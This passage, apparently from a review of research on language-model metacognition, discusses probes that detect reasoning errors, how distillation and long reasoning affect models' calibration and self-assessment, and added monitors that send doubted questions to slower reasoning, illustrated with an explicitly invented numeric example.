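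Activity of the second kind exists. Probes could often detect that Gemma 2 2B was about to write a wrong digit in a sum. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) looked for something similar in longer medical reasoning, comparing a model before and after distillation (here, training on another model's written reasoning). A probe of the model's activity at the end of each step predicted which steps a judge would call wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.82 both before and after distillation. Part of this performance came from superficial clues, such as the step's position in the reasoning, so the internal sign of error is weaker than the figure suggests.

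Cautious wording in the written text also signaled errors. Steps that contained it were about 24 percentage points more likely to be wrong than steps that didn't. After distillation, the model gave more accurate final answers but made more factual errors in its intermediate steps, while the amount of cautious wording barely changed. Its hedges still marked the less reliable steps, so it kept much of its sensitivity, but it lost its calibration because the hedges no longer reflected how unreliable the steps had become overall.

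It is much less clear whether models use such internal signs to stop or backtrack. Kumaran and colleagues regard this as an open question and suspect that their steering method may not transfer easily, because uncertainty in a long piece of reasoning is spread over many steps. They cite evidence that steering can change how often a model does such things. As with steering a model towards abstaining, this evidence alone would show that researchers can trigger backtracking, but not that a sense of error normally triggers it.

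Researchers could test this directly with activation patching. They would leave a correct step unchanged in the text but insert the activity from a wrong version of it at the point where the probe detects errors. If the model then went back to check the step more often, and random activity of the same size had no such effect, the internal sign of error would be contributing to control. The reverse test would remove that sign after a real mistake and measure how many corrections remained, since rereading the text can explain those.

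### Better reasoning, worse self-assessment

Liu and colleagues collect several studies in which reasoning models make poor use of information about themselves. In one, by Haoxi Li and others, the models' activity predicted how well they would do, but they often failed to monitor themselves effectively or change their approach. In another, DeepSeek-R1 could not keep track of the length of its own reasoning, though smaller models trained on its output had reliable internal estimates of how far through the reasoning they were. This resembles the case of the model that could use line lengths but didn't have them in a form it could report. However, the tracking failure and the internal estimates were found in different models, so they don't show that one model had the information and couldn't use it.

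The survey describes a study by Sha and colleagues in which long reasoning improved models' performance but lowered their sensitivity, making it harder for them to judge their own answers. In some model families, the smallest reasoning model had the highest sensitivity. Distillation also reduced the sensitivity of smaller models. The study used only tasks that involve manipulating digits, so the results may not apply to other subjects.

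Extending the invented example shows why this is easy to overlook. Suppose that reasoning raises the model's correct answers from 60 to 90 out of 100, but that the model now says "I know" on 95% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones. Its *d*′ has fallen from 1.1 to about 0.6. The model scores 80 points if it answers everything, far more than before, but 77 if it answers only after saying "I know". It is much better at the task, but under this scoring rule, withholding the answers it doubts now lowers its score.

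Long reasoning could have this effect because it produces arguments for whatever answer it reaches. When Ackerman tested models in their reasoning mode, they put nearly all their probability on one option, so he had little variation in confidence to relate to their choices. He notes that a signal of doubt may still have existed before the model settled on its answer.

Reasoning models make some use of such signals. In Kumaran's experiment, four reasoning models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones in all 16 combinations of model and test, by 5 to 26 percentage points. However, the models could see their written reasoning when they decided whether to abstain, so they may have judged that text instead of using an internal signal.

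Models that check their work more don't always check it better. One study in the survey found that reflective passages often had little effect on a model's confidence. Another found that reasoning models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters corrected some errors when told to reflect but introduced new ones. *Think²* (2026), however, tripled the number of successful self-corrections with a prompt that divides the work into planning, monitoring and evaluation. The prompt worked best with models already trained to reason, and its extra structure could burden ordinary models. Such a prompt changes how a model checks its written work, and the improvement doesn't require better access to the model's internal states.

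### Monitors that designers add

If a model doesn't reliably act on its own signs of trouble, its designers can build a system around it that does. The correction loop that Sun and colleagues built around a probe is a simple example. Other systems start with quick answers and switch to slower reasoning when a separate component flags a problem as needing it. *Think²* includes such a component, a controller that sets how much effort to spend on each problem.

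The invented model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. It says "I don't know" about 36 of the 100, and its answers to 24 of those are wrong. If slow reasoning corrects half of the wrong answers and never changes a right one to a wrong one, using it on only those 36 questions raises the number of correct answers from 60 to 72.

| Questions sent for slow reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Total correct |
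|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 |
| 36 at random | 7.2 | 67.2 |
| The 36 "I don't know" answers | 12 | 72 |
| All 100 | 20 | 80 |

Using slow reasoning only on the questions the model doubts achieves 60% of the possible improvement with 36% of the slow reasoning. An outside probe that picked the same 36 questions would give the same result, even if the model had never expressed any doubt.

A monitor can also prevent unnecessary reasoning by stopping a model when it has done enough. Liu and colleagues describe a method that checks for signs of reflection during reasoning and determines when the model can stop. This shortened the reasoning by almost 35% with little loss of accuracy. Another method trained the part that reasons separately from the part that controls the reasoning, which improved accuracy and reduced repetition. In a third, a probe on the model's activity improved decisions about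 when to use an external tool, such as a search engine.

The success of these systems shows that the model contains this information and that acting on it helps. To find out how much of the control comes from the model itself, researchers can switch off the added monitor and check whether the model still slows down on problems it is about to get wrong.
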